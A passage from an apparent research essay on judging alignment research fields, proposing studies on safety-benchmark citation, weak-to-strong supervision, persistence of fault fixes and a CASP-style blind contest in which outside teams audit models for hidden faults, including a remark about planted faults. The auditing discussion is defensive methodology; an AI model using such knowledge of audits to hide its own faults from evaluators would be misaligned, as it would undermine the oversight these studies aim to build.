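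The amyloid case shows why an argument should not be judged by how convincing it sounds. Most experts found the amyloid argument convincing, and its genetics was sound, but it extended a result from a rare disease to a common one, and that step was doubtful. Alignment researchers take a similar step when they extend results from today's models to later ones. The test should therefore identify which step has the least evidence and who is working on it. People inside a field may be poorly placed to do this because they have already accepted the argument. It would be better for critics to choose the weakest step and for supporters to say in advance what finding would make them doubt it.

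One reasonable objection is that giving arguments this much weight favours people who argue well over people who build things. Theorists' intuitions have often been wrong, as Ren and colleagues found when they looked at which benchmarks rise with capability. A good argument can also support a method that doesn't work yet, as was true of contact prediction for more than a decade. The test is most useful when a line of work fails it, because if researchers can't say how their score bears on any danger, more results of the same kind won't help. Passing the test is weaker evidence, so it is still worth keeping some people on other approaches.

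### Studies that would fill the empty cells

The easiest study would test whether people responded to the criticism of safety benchmarks. Researchers could count the papers that cite TruthfulQA, ETHICS or QuALITY scores as evidence of safety in 2023 and 2025, and do the same for benchmarks of similar age that Ren and colleagues found less tied to capability. If use of the criticised benchmarks doubled while use of the others tripled, people had probably taken some notice, but not if both tripled. Someone would have to read each paper to judge whether it treats the score as evidence of safety, so the researchers could use a random sample. With 300 papers from each group and year, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

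For weak-to-strong supervision, researchers can still set the rule before the result is known. The papers on transfer and blind spots date from April and May 2026. Someone could publish a definition now, then compare papers published in 2025 with those published in 2027 on two measures: the share that test a method on a different kind of data from the training set, and the share that separately report accuracy on the teacher's mistakes. If these shares hardly change, the response test would count against the field.

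The survival cells need a yearly count of the independent groups working on rival approaches. For weak-to-strong supervision, these approaches include debate and other kinds of scalable oversight. For benchmarks, they include open-ended attacks by human testers and arguments from a system's design. It is harder to decide how few groups are too few, but CASP's archives could help. CASP publishes the predictions from each round, so a historian could count how many groups entered the contact category between 1996 and 2010, when contact prediction was of little practical use, and how many of them were still there when the method began to work. That would give one real figure for how small a minority can become and still recover, which the formal models don't provide.

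To check the arguments behind safety benchmarks, researchers could draw 50 benchmark papers at random and have two readers independently look in each for a named danger, the steps from the score to that danger, and a finding that would show one of those steps to be wrong. The readers' agreement matters as much as the totals. If they often disagreed about whether a paper made an argument at all, the argument test would be too vague to use.

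A persistence study would strengthen the carry-over row. Researchers could take the winning method for each of the ten faults in the August study, train the resulting models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, and repeat the held-out tests at intervals. They would also need to put an untreated model through the same further training, since that training might change the behaviour by itself.

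The most ambitious study would copy CASP. A developer that finds a serious fault in a model could keep the details confidential for a few months, as experimenters do with new protein structures for CASP. Outside teams would get that model, along with others in which the developer had found no serious fault, and try to identify which were faulty and how. Assessors who didn't know which team had used which method would mark the answers. With 40 models, half of them faulty, a team that guessed would have less than a 1% chance of classifying 28 or more correctly. Separate categories for SAEs, probes and purely behavioural methods would give each approach its own score, as CASP did for contact prediction.

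These faults would have arisen by accident, so they would be a fairer test than planted ones. But they would include only faults that the developer had found. One of the supposedly sound models might well have a fault that the developer had missed, and a team that identified it would lose marks unless the assessors followed up its answer.
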